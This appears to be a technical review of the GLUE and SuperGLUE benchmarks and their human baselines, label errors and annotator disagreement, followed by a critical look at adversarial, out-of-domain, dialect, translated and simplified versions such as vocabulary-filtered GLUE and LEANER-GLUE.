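In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured how well people do on GLUE. They hired non-expert workers and gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, with the correct answers available. Workers who got at least 65% of these right moved on to the test examples, a sample of 500 per task (145 for WNLI). Five workers labelled each example and their majority vote counted as the human answer, so the baseline measures small groups of briefly trained people rather than individuals. The human baseline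 was 87.1, while the best model in May 2019, a BERT variant that Nangia and Bowman call BigBird, scored 83.9.

WNLI accounts for all of that gap. People scored 95.9 on it and BigBird scored 65.1, the majority baseline, which lowers BigBird's overall average by 3.4 points relative to people's. On the other eight tasks, people averaged 85.9 and BigBird 86.2. The two were about level on these tasks, because BigBird was tested on the corrected version of QNLI and people on the original, which probably gave the model a slight advantage.

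BigBird beat the workers on QQP, MRPC and QNLI. On QQP it got 89.6% right, compared with their 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the QQP labels, whereas a model can learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 examples. When they fine-tuned BERT on only 500 examples, its QQP accuracy fell to 75.4%, below the workers'. Some of the "superhuman" performance on QQP therefore comes from familiarity with the dataset.

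Microsoft (2019) reported that its MT-DNN model passed the human baseline on 6 June 2019, with a score of 87.6. By early July the best score was 88.4. In the same months, developers raised accuracy on WNLI to as much as 90.4% by generating extra training data, which added 2.8 points to the GLUE average. Much of the final gain that took models past the human baseline probably came from this one tiny task.

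### SuperGLUE

The creators of *SuperGLUE* asked other researchers to propose harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They set six rules:

- The task tests whether a system can understand and reason about English text.
- Current systems cannot solve it, but most college-educated English speakers can. This excludes texts that need specialist knowledge, such as medical notes.
- An automatic metric agrees well with human judgement of the answers.
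- Public training data already exists.
- The input and output formats are fairly simple.
- The licence allows researchers to use and redistribute the data.

They then tested BERT and human workers on the remaining candidate tasks and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. Eight tasks were left, including RTE and a new version of the Winograd pronoun problems from GLUE.

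A model passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE about 20 months after the benchmark's release. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, against 89.8 for humans, and a combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 a week later. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's.

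They also argue that the comparison is unfair to people. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score comes from only 100 test examples, while models answer the full test set. For a yes-or-no task on which people score 89%, 100 examples leave a margin of error of about six points either way. Averaging over eight tasks shrinks the margin to roughly one point, which is still much larger than DeBERTa's first lead of a tenth of a point. The date when models passed humans is therefore uncertain, though the test clearly had little room left for improvement.

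*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) reverses the ranking, putting humans ahead of DeBERTa by 88.7 to 87.6, because it includes two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out. It also uses a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results more than an ordinary average does, but that change alone doesn't put humans ahead. On the eight official tasks, the geometric mean still favours DeBERTa, by 89.9 to 89.1.

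### Who still reports GLUE in 2026

Researchers still use GLUE in 2026 to compare training methods and small models. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on CoLA, MRPC, MNLI, QNLI and RTE for a type of network that sends each input through only some of its parts. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) uses GLUE to test a change to BERT. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter, report results on a selection of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks.

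For these users, whether a difference of a few points is real matters more than a score's distance from the human baseline. The mixture-of-experts paper reports each model's best validation result from five random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about two points, as they can on RTE, picking the best of five adds more than two points on average.

### Wrong labels and real disagreement

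Some of the labels in these tests are wrong. Declerck and colleagues give an example from BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task. According to the passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true".

In other cases, careful readers disagree about the label. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) includes an MNLI pair with the premise "What changed?" and the hypothesis "Nothing changed." A reader who thinks the question implies that something changed will choose "contradiction", and one who thinks a question makes no claim will choose "neutral".

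Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, measured how much annotators disagree on MNLI. Each MNLI development example has five labels, and the majority label is the official answer. They took 1,599 examples from the matched set on which only three of the five labels agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. They screened workers with examples on which nearly everyone agrees, and kept inserting such examples to catch careless answers.

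The new majority differed from the old one on 31.8% of the examples, or about 508, which is 5.1% of the whole matched development set. Five votes are too few to settle a close question. If 60% of all readers prefer one of two labels, the majority in a group of five will pick the other one 32% of the time.

A model that always gave the answer most people prefer would thus lose about five points on matched MNLI. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* lists DeBERTa's accuracy on the matched test set as 91.9%. If the test set resembles the development set, labels that differ from the answer most people prefer could explain up to five of the eight missing points, though they may explain less if the model has learned the labellers' habits. Nie and colleagues found that the best models of the time were nearly perfect on examples where people agreed but barely better than guessing where they didn't.

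Collecting more votes doesn't separate mistakes from real disagreement, so in *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the low-agreement MNLI examples and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

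In one example, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "entailment", apparently after misreading the cents as dollars, and later rejected the explanation. Of the 500 examples, 188 (37.6%) had at least one such error. With the errors removed, the examples still had 1.5 accepted labels on average, so both errors and multiple accepted labels are common in this part of MNLI. The errors are in the new labels, so 37.6% is not an error rate for MNLI's official answers.

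Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement with several sources of error:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Y is the label an annotator gives on one occasion, and μ is the true label. The difficulty of the example contributes β, the annotator's lasting tendencies contribute ρ, and passing causes such as tiredness contribute σ. There is evidence for all three kinds of error in the VariErr data. Extra annotators help average out ρ and σ, but not β, which is the same for everyone who labels the example. If the sentence is ambiguous, the benchmark's developers have to rewrite it, drop it or accept more than one answer.

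### What each kind of new version repairs

People have rebuilt GLUE in several ways, and no single one repairs every fault.

| Change | What it repairs | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Strong models with almost equal scores | Weak models stay near the floor, and the new tasks saturate too |
| Adversarial edits | High scores that small changes of wording can destroy | Edits may change the right answer |
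| Test sets from other sources | High scores based on cues peculiar to one dataset | Other datasets may define the labels differently |
| Corrected labels | A ceiling lowered by mistakes | Shortcuts and real disagreement remain |
| Translation or dialect conversion | A test limited to standard English | Labels and word overlap may change |
| Simpler text | Low scores caused by rare words or facts | Shortcuts may become stronger |

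*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks to create an adversarial version, AdvGLUE. Some attacks replace words with near-synonyms or add typing errors, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others add distractions, such as a web address at the end of a question. The average score of ELECTRA-large, a relative of BERT, fell from 93.16 to 41.69, while random guessing would score about 47. The score could fall below that because the researchers kept automatic edits that fooled several other models, much as the hard subset of SNLI keeps the examples on which fastText fails. The score is good evidence that such edits can mislead ELECTRA, but it doesn't show how often ordinary text would.

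Only about one in ten of the automatic edits passed human review, which required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label. The rest either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The programs that made the edits were designed to fool a model, so a careful simplification should do less damage. Even so, anyone who rewrites GLUE automatically needs people to check the labels afterwards.

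*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the GLUE training data but adds 15 test sets from other sources, covering eight of the tasks. For example, a model trained on the film reviews in SST-2 is tested on reviews from Amazon and Yelp, and a model trained on RTE is tested on HANS. ELECTRA-large scored highest of the 21 models tested, with 74.6, down from 89.2 on the usual GLUE data.

People scored 81.3 on samples of the GLUE-X test sets, compared with an average of 85.9 on the same eight GLUE tasks in Nangia and Bowman's study. The two studies used different annotators, but people probably also do a few points worse on GLUE-X than on GLUE. One likely reason is that labels mean different things in different datasets. GLUE-X tests models trained on MRPC with QQP and vice versa, but MRPC can treat two sentences as paraphrases even if one has extra detail, while such detail can make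 two Quora questions distinct. The seven-point gap between models and people on GLUE-X is therefore a fairer measure of what the models lack than their 15-point drop from GLUE.

Correcting labels is expensive if experts have to reread everything. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models relabel samples from four datasets. Two experts then reviewed the examples where the models' combined answer differed from the official label. They found wrong labels on 6% to 21% of the examples. Even PAWS, the word-swapping test, had the wrong label on 6%, the lowest rate of the four, although at least four of its five raters had agreed on every pair. Language models' scores rose by up to 15% with the corrected labels.

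However, this method favours the models. The experts reviewed only examples where the models disagreed with the official label, so a correction could only turn a model error into a correct answer. To get an unbiased score, they would also have to review a random sample of the examples where the models and the label agreed.

Converting GLUE into another dialect tests how well a model handles that dialect, which the original benchmark can't measure. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents rules for converting GLUE sentences into African American Vernacular English. The rules cover 11 features of the dialect, and fluent speakers judged whether the results were acceptable. These features can lower a model's score, which matters when someone uses a GLUE result to decide whether a system works for all its users.

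Translating a premise and its hypothesis separately can reduce the number of words they share, as Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) found in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*. For example, the translator may choose one word for "doctor" in the premise and another in the hypothesis. A model that relies on word overlap can then score differently even if both translations are correct.

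### A French GLUE for a small model

Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, needed a version of GLUE for a model that had learned only French. The model has 125 million parameters and trained on 92 million words. They proceeded as follows:

1. A language model translates the English training and evaluation examples into French.
2. Each translated example keeps its English label.
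3. The French model trains on the translated examples with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of new weights and leaves the pretrained ones unchanged.
4. For comparison, the same French model trains and is tested on the original English examples.

The paper's main comparison changes both the language and the "rank", which controls the number of added weights. The table uses the paper's other English run, which has the same rank as the French one, so that only the language differs. Scores are accuracies averaged over five seeds.

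| Task | English examples | French examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.9 | 65.8 | +2.9 |
| RTE | 52.9 | 58.3 | +5.4 |
| MRPC | 68.6 | 71.7 | +3.1 |
| WSC | 58.9 | 56.5 | −2.3 |
| MNLI | 64.3 | 52.2 | −12.1 |
| **Average** | **61.5** | **60.9** | **−0.6** |

Wasserman and Beauchemin suggest that translation helps on tasks about relations between sentences and hurts on tasks that need world knowledge, such as MNLI. This explanation is hard to accept because RTE and MNLI are both entailment tasks, and the news sentences in RTE also require plenty of world knowledge. The translation may have damaged MNLI in particular, for example by changing its word overlap or making some labels wrong. Checking a few hundred translated pairs by hand would help settle this.

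The gains are also modest in absolute terms. On MRPC, the model trained on English does no better than always answering "equivalent", and the French version still falls short of the 73.9% that a classifier reached on the English data by counting shared words. The researchers did not run an English model on the same translated examples, so the gains might not depend on the model having learned French. They left two further tasks, QQP and MultiRC, at their English values to save money, and warn against comparing the results with those of English models.

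### The case for simpler text

A GLUE question can require several skills at once. To decide whether a sentence answers "When did the third Digimon series begin?", a model needs some grammar, a sense of what counts as an answer, and a way to handle the word "Digimon". A large model has seen that word many times, but a model trained on a small corpus may never have seen it, so a wrong answer from the small model doesn't show whether it understands questions about dates.

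Two models with different weaknesses can get the same score. In an invented example, both take a test with two equally common labels. Model A has learned the words in 60% of the examples and can make the required inference in 80% of those. Model B has learned the words in 80% of the examples and can make the inference in 60% of those. Both guess on the remaining examples and get half of them right, so each scores 74%.

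- Model A scores 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%.
- Model B scores 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%.

Suppose two models, A and B, score the same on the original test, but A would score 90% and B 80% if every word were familiar. A simplified version could therefore separate them, and B's developers would learn from it that they should work on inference instead of vocabulary.

The French model provides some evidence that rare words mislead small models. Wasserman and Beauchemin also tested it on translated minimal pairs about matters such as whether an answer fits its question. It chose the correct sentence only 34% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. In one group of pairs, the correct French sentence regularly contained the rarer word, such as "médecin" (doctor) rather than "chaise" (chair), and the model chose the sentence with the more common word. A score that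 far below chance reflects word frequency much more than a failure to follow a conversation. These grammar-style tests used no fine-tuning, so the effect on GLUE tasks may be smaller.

The idea also has precedents in CoLA, HANS and SuperGLUE, which all restrict their vocabulary or subject matter. This helps to avoid mistaking a gap in a model's vocabulary or factual knowledge for a lack of the ability being tested.

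### The case against simpler text

A developer who wants to predict how a model will handle real news or questions should test it on text with its natural share of rare words, because knowing words is part of knowing a language. A high score on a simplified version would be misleading for this purpose. Simplification is useful for finding out why a model fails.

Simplifying the text can also make the original label wrong. For example, CoLA includes "many evidence was provided" as an unacceptable sentence. A program asked to simplify it could easily produce "a lot of evidence was provided", which is acceptable. In NLI, replacing a precise word with a vaguer one can turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

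Simplifying the text may also strengthen shortcuts. For example, if a premise says "physician" and its hypothesis says "doctor", a simplified version might use "doctor" in both. A model then no longer needs to know that the words are synonyms, and counting shared words works better. This should happen often, because a smaller vocabulary generally leaves fewer ways to say the same thing. Keeping only the original sentences made of common words avoids rewriting, but it reduces the number of examples and changes which kinds remain. LEANER-GLUE, which a language model rewrote, keeps more examples but has a greater risk that the rewriting changed the correct label.

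Simpler words won't make up for a shortage of training examples. When Nangia and Bowman cut the MNLI training set from 393,000 examples to 500, BERT's accuracy on the matched test set fell from 86.7% to 61.8%, with the same vocabulary and pretraining. Filtering can make the shortage worse because it removes sentences the model could have learned from.

Scores on simplified text can't be compared with published GLUE scores. Developers can avoid most of this problem by testing each model on both the original and simplified versions of the same examples. They should also test a hypothesis-only model and a classifier that sees only word overlap on both versions. If the word-overlap classifier gains as much from the simpler text as the language model does, the language model's higher score is not evidence that rare words had lowered its score on the original. Relabelling a few hundred simplified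 examples would show how often the original labels are still correct.

### Whether a fixed set of tasks can measure general understanding

Critics of GLUE have a more basic objection, which applies equally to harder and simpler versions. Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no finite dataset can represent a general ability, because it always reflects particular texts, tasks and choices. The selection of SuperGLUE's eight tasks supports their argument. Its creators chose from whatever other researchers proposed, and required that BERT do badly on the tasks and that the licences permit reuse. These rules are sensible for a competition, but they don't make the tasks a representative sample of language understanding.

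Bowman, who worked on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, wrote *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) with Dahl. They think good benchmarks are possible, but object to the move towards adversarial and out-of-domain tests because such tests guarantee low scores for current models while making it less clear which ability the scores measure. The AdvGLUE result that was worse than random guessing is an example. They ask instead for better task design, reliable labels, enough examples to detect small differences between models, and attention to social bias.

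Wallach and colleagues (2025, cited by Chew and colleagues) draw on the social sciences to argue that anyone evaluating a generative AI system should define the concept being measured, explain how the test turns it into a number, and check that the number reflects the concept. GLUE's average has never met this standard for "general language understanding". A simplified version could come closer if its developers made a narrower claim, for instance that it measures whether a model recognises entailment between short sentences made of common words. They could then test that claim with partial-input baselines, overlap checks and fresh human labels.

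## Simplifying GLUE by keeping only examples with familiar words

The easiest way to simplify GLUE is to delete every example that contains an unfamiliar word. Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, did this with a list of words that people say to young children, and filtered the pretraining text with the same list. They wanted to know whether very small models do badly because ordinary English has too large a vocabulary for them. If so, a model with a few million parameters should benefit from pretraining on text with a smaller vocabulary.

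### The word list and the filter

The procedure, known as vocabulary filtering, has five steps:

1. Take the transcripts in AO-CHILDES, a corpus of speech addressed to children, split them at the spaces and drop nonsense such as "bababa". About 21,000 different words remain.
2. Go through web pages, books and Wikipedia, and keep a sentence or a 110-word passage only if every word in it is on the list. Numerals are allowed.
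3. Pretrain small versions of RoBERTa on the text that is left.
4. Filter the GLUE examples with the same list.
5. Fine-tune each model for five passes through the training data and record its best validation result, averaged over three random seeds.

In an invented entailment example, the premise is "The dog ran into the lake to get the ball" and the hypothesis is "The dog got wet". Children hear all of these words, so the filter keeps the pair with its label. If the premise has "reservoir" instead of "lake", and "reservoir" is not on the list, the filter removes the whole pair, although the inference is the same. The list consists of word forms, so it can include a verb but not its past tense.

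Step 2 leaves about 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Deshpande's *Dataset Card for constrained_language (pre-training data for simplified English)*, about six million of the nine million training passages are separate sentences joined together, so the models are trained on much less connected text than usual.

A short word list also saves parameters, because a model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Deshpande and colleagues point out that with 200 numbers per token, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would use up all the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model. A vocabulary of 20,000 would leave six million for the layers that combine the words.

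### Results with and without pretraining

The researchers fine-tuned models of 19 shapes, with 1.25 to 16 million parameters. To measure the effect of pretraining, they also fine-tuned a copy of each model with random starting weights. The table shows eight of the shapes. Embedding size is how many numbers represent a token when it enters the network, and hidden size is how many represent it inside. The first two models differ only in the size of one step within each layer.

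| Layers, embedding size, hidden size | Parameters (millions) | Unfiltered GLUE | Filtered GLUE | Filtered, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 32, 32 (inner size 64) | 1.25 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 48.7 |
| 1, 32, 32 (inner size 128) | 1.25 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| 8, 256, 32 | 6.10 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| 1, 256, 256 | 10.71 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 50.5 |
| 2, 256, 256 | 11.50 | 54.3 | 59.4 | 51.2 |
| 8, 32, 256 | 11.89 | 47.0 | 48.4 | 49.8 |
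| 4, 256, 256 | 13.08 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 47.2 |
| 8, 256, 256 | 16.24 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 40.2 |

The paper states that pretraining helped every shape, but the scores in its table contradict this. Three of the 19 shapes did worse with pretraining (one scored 48.39 with it and 49.80 without), and three more gained less than a point. These six include all three models with fewer than two million parameters. The claim that pretraining already helps at 1.25 million parameters therefore depends on one model's gain of 0.24 points, while the other model of that size lost 1.49 points. The smallest model with a clear gain has 6.1 million parameters.

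The largest gains also probably overstate the benefit of pretraining. Seven of the models with eight layers gained 13 to 17 points, but they had scored only about 40 without pretraining, while most of the other shapes scored around 50. Always choosing the majority label earns about 40 on ordinary GLUE, so these seven probably learned almost nothing without pretraining. The best model with pretraining scored 60.7, and the best one without it scored 52.1. That gap of 8.6 points is a fairer estimate of how much pretraining helps at this scale.

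### Whether the filtered tasks are easier

Eighteen of the 19 pretrained models scored higher on filtered GLUE than on the full version, and the average gain across all 19 was 3.8 points. The filtered examples may be easier for any model, or only for models that have learned the same 21,000 words.

A second experiment helps to decide between the two. Deshpande and colleagues pretrained ten of the shapes again on the same number of passages of ordinary text. They report the results as percentage changes, which convert to these average scores:

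| Pretraining text | Filtered GLUE | Unfiltered GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered with the word list | 53.6 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | 47.5 | 48.1 |

Models pretrained on ordinary text did no better on the filtered tasks than on the full ones. One possible reason is that filtering also removes training examples, which could cancel out the benefit of simpler words. Models did better on the filtered tasks when their pretraining text had gone through the same filter, so developers may gain very little from filtering the benchmark alone.

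Pretraining on simple text did not hurt scores on full GLUE either. Only three of the ten model shapes scored higher after training on ordinary text than on simple text, by about 2% at most. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary-text models also had a larger token vocabulary and trained on continuous passages.

### Perplexity and GLUE scores

The central finding of the study concerns perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its pretraining text. The researchers hide some tokens, let the model predict them, and compute

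perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ) ]

where N is the number of hidden tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token in position i. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so if good pretraining leads to good GLUE scores, the correlation between the two should be negative.

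The Spearman correlation between perplexity and GLUE scores was −0.67 on filtered GLUE (p far below 0.01) and −0.17 on unfiltered GLUE (p = 0.28). If perplexity and unfiltered scores were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as −0.17 would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. If the contrast between the two versions is real, filtered GLUE is worth using because it can detect differences in pretraining between small models that the full benchmark misses.

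The two coefficients are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper gives the sample size as 32 models, and with so few, a measured correlation of −0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to +0.2. The contrast is also absent among the 19 models in the paper's main table, where the correlation calculated from the printed scores is −0.40 on filtered GLUE and −0.38 on unfiltered GLUE. The difference must come mostly from another 27 models, some of them undertrained, whose individual scores the paper plots but does not list.

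The researchers also measured perplexity on filtered text. A model that predicts simple sentences well might do better on tasks made of simple sentences, whether or not those tasks test understanding better.

Even on filtered GLUE, perplexity does not reliably predict which finished model will do best. Going from two layers to four and then eight lowered perplexity from 6.07 to 5.28 and then 4.80, but the GLUE score rose from 59.4 to 60.7 and then fell to 56.3. The paper reports only averages over the tasks, so readers cannot tell which tasks caused the fall.

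### Zero-shot scores of a larger model

Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of labelled examples. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, asked whether pretraining on simple text would let small models do without them. Zero-shot evaluation tests a model on a task without training it on that task's examples. The model receives the question as text, and its answer is the option it gives the higher probability.

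They filtered SlimPajama, a large collection of web text and books, with the same word list, this time allowing up to 1.5% of the words in a passage to be off the list. They trained what they call Simple models, with 100 million and 165 million parameters, on 22 billion tokens of the filtered text. They compared these with Pythia and OPT, two families of models trained on ordinary text.

Four of the eight tests are GLUE tasks. The other four are COPA, which involves choosing the more likely cause or effect; PIQA, which covers everyday physical knowledge; ARC-Easy, which has school science questions; and BLiMP, which consists of minimal pairs. The filtered versions contain only examples whose words are all on the list.

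| Task | Simple 165M, unfiltered | Simple 165M, filtered | Pythia 1B, unfiltered | Pythia 1B, filtered | Chance, as listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| RTE | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MNLI | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| COPA | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| PIQA | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
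| ARC-Easy | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | **0.56** | **0.64** | **0.61** | **0.62** | **0.45** |

Muckatira and colleagues emphasise that the Simple model, at 0.64, beats a Pythia model six times its size on the filtered tasks. The GLUE results give little support to this. No model in the study scored above 0.37 on MNLI. On MRPC, a model can score 0.67 to 0.68 by always answering "equivalent", so a score 17 points above the listed chance level of 0.50 is not evidence of ability.

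The Simple model's gain on SST-2 may come from a change in the label balance. On the unfiltered reviews, it scored 0.49 and Pythia 160M scored 0.51. On the filtered reviews, they scored 0.64 and 0.36. Both pairs add up to 1, as they would if one model always answered "negative" and the other always answered "positive". In that case, the scores would not measure how well either model understands the reviews, and the 15-point gain would only show that the filter kept more reviews with one label than with the other.

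That leaves RTE, where the score rose from 0.56 to 0.79. The paper and its appendix don't report how many examples of each task survived the filter, but the filtered RTE test probably has about 14 questions. The eight models in the main comparison have only five different scores on it, 0.50, 0.57, 0.64, 0.71 and 0.79, which match 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 correct answers out of 14. A larger set could produce the same five scores, but that would be unlikely. With 14 questions, the rise from 0.56 to 0.79 amounts to about three questions. Random guessing would get at least 11 of the 14 right about 3% of the time, and testing eight models makes it more likely that at least one would score that high by chance.

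The comparison with Pythia depends on those few RTE questions. Without RTE, Pythia 1B averages 0.63 on the other seven filtered tasks and the Simple model averages 0.62. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the Simple model's average on the filtered tasks other than BLiMP, from 0.62 with no examples to 0.54 with four.

The study's stronger evidence comes from tests outside GLUE. Muckatira and colleagues also trained pairs of equal-sized models, one on simple text and one on ordinary text, using about 2.1 billion tokens for each model. At 165 million parameters, the simple-text model scored higher than the ordinary-text model on filtered PIQA (65.3% to 56.5%) and filtered ARC-Easy (39.8% to 37.2%). On unfiltered ARC-Easy, the simple-text model scored lower (33.0% to 37.0%). These results support the idea that a small model does better when its training text and its test use the same limited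 vocabulary.

### How many examples survive

Deshpande and colleagues don't report how many GLUE examples remained after filtering either. The nearest published figures are in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The challenge's organisers filtered GLUE by the vocabulary of their pretraining corpus, a mixture of speech, subtitles, books and Wikipedia.

| Task | Training examples in GLUE | After filtering | Share kept | Test examples left |
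|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,551 | 8,164 | 95% | 1,019 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 50,528 | 75% | 508 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 243,498 | 67% | 26,889 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 259,780 | 66% | 6,562 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 1,579 | 43% | 177 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 43,917 | 42% | 2,286 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 858 | 34% | 99 |

The filter removes the most examples from tasks built from news and encyclopedia text, and RTE and MRPC had little data to begin with. A word list based only on speech to children is probably even stricter, which is consistent with its RTE test set having 14 questions instead of 99.

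An example's length, as well as its subject, affects whether the filter keeps it, because one unfamiliar word is enough to remove it. If each word has a probability q of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance of keeping an n-word example is qⁿ. When q is 0.98, the filter keeps about 85% of eight-word examples but only 36% of fifty-word ones.

SST-2 provides a rough check on whether the filter favors shorter text. The filter kept 75% of the training examples, which are mostly fragments. If the 508 remaining test examples come from the 872 full sentences in the development set, it kept only 58% of those. Filtered GLUE therefore tests models on shorter text as well as more common words, and a higher score could come from either.

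### What the filter leaves in place

Unlike rewriting, filtering keeps the original sentences with their original labels, so it can't introduce new labelling errors. It doesn't correct old ones either.

The shortcuts stay too. Children hear telltale words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", so a filter that removes "reservoir" keeps them.

Filtering may even make word overlap a better cue. A pair that repeats its words has fewer different words that could be missing from the list. If each different word had a 95% chance of being on the list, the filter would keep about 60% of pairs with ten different words and 46% of pairs with fifteen. Pairs with high overlap tend to have particular labels, so the filter could also shift the label balance. Neither study tested a hypothesis-only model or an overlap classifier on its filtered tasks, so the size of these effects is unknown.

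A sentence made of familiar words can still be hard to understand. "The House passed the bill" has only words that a child might know, but understanding it takes some knowledge of politics. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* acknowledges that word filtering does not control for sentence length, grammar or style.

A word on the list may also be too rare in the training text for the model to learn it well. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), a study of small bilingual models, keeps only test words that occur in all of its English baseline corpora. For its word-similarity test, it also drops words that the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits into several tokens, since this can happen to infrequent words even when they are in the training text. Another way to exclude infrequent words would be to require a minimum number of occurrences in the pretraining text.

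Developers can separate the effect of vocabulary from most of the other effects of filtering by making a second version of GLUE with no restriction on words. It should match the filtered version in label balance and number of training and test examples, and its examples should be of similar length. If a model still scores higher on the filtered version, the familiar words are the most likely reason.

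## Simplifying GLUE by having a language model rewrite it

A vocabulary filter deletes the example about the dog and the reservoir, but a language model can change "reservoir" to "lake" and keep the pair. LEANER-GLUE applies this idea to all nine GLUE tasks. Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025), in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, built it to test models with 14 million parameters or fewer, which they had pretrained on 71 million tokens of simplified text. They wanted the pretraining text and the test to share a small vocabulary and assume the same limited knowledge. The original GLUE uses a much larger vocabulary and assumes much more knowledge. One hard sentence they cite is about Thebes holding power until the 12th Dynasty, when Amenemhet I established a capital near Memphis.

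### How the rewriting works

The procedure runs separately for each task:

1. A language model receives an example with its correct label and rewrites it for preschool children. The prompt asks for the simplest possible grammar and at most 2,000 common words, and it requires the new text to fit the label.
2. In a separate request, a language model receives the rewritten example without the label and predicts the label.
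3. If the prediction matches the official label, the rewritten example goes into LEANER-GLUE.
4. If fewer than 70% of the task's examples have passed, the rest return to step 1 in their original form.

Yang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to simplify their pretraining text. They say only that "an LLM" rewrote GLUE and checked the labels, but it was probably GPT-4 again.

The prompt also has fixed rules for names and other specifics:

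- A person gets a new name with the same first letter, from a list of 26 male and 26 female names. "Cinderella" becomes "Charlotte".
- The rewriter drops place names where it can. Otherwise it uses the first two letters and the kind of place, so "France" becomes "FR country".
- Exact times become vague unless the text depends on them. "6:00 a.m." becomes "early in the morning".
- Titles of works become descriptions in common words.

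Some of the prompt's examples are factually wrong. They replace "1945" with "the late 20th century" and "Divine Comedy", a poem, with "a famous drama". The rules can also give different things the same name. Australia and Austria both become "AU country", and Mark and Mike in the same story both become Matthew. A label can depend on such details, so step 2 is necessary.

The place codes cause another problem for anyone who uses the dataset with a model pretrained on ordinary English. "France" is easier for such a model than "FR country", which is common in the simplified corpus but not in ordinary English.

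### One pair from start to finish

The following MNLI pair is invented. The last column gives the label that a careful reader would choose.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In 1987, Margaret Holloway relocated from Lisbon to Vienna to restore medieval manuscripts. | Holloway spent her whole life in Portugal. | Contradiction |
| First rewrite | A long time ago, Madison moved from LI city to VI city to fix old books. | Madison lived in PO country all her life. | Neutral |
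| Second rewrite | A long time ago, Madison moved from LI city to VI city to fix old books. | Madison never left LI city. | Contradiction |

The first rewrite follows every rule, but the original label no longer fits. The original pair is a contradiction because Vienna is not in Portugal, but a reader can't tell whether "VI city" is in "PO country". If the checking model answers "neutral", the example fails, and it gets another try only if the task is still below 70%.

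The second rewrite passes. It is easy to read, its label is correct, and it no longer requires any knowledge of geography. But it adds the word "never", which was not in the original hypothesis and is strongly associated with the contradiction label in MNLI. The label check can't detect this because it only compares two labels.

### How many examples survive

| Task | Training examples: GLUE | Kept | Coverage | Validation examples: GLUE | Kept | Coverage |
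|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,551 | 7,443 | 87.0% | 1,043 | 905 | 86.8% |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 64,523 | 95.8% | 872 | 842 | 96.6% |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 2,730 | 74.4% | 408 | 334 | 81.9% |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 4,415 | 76.8% | 1,500 | 1,097 | 73.1% |
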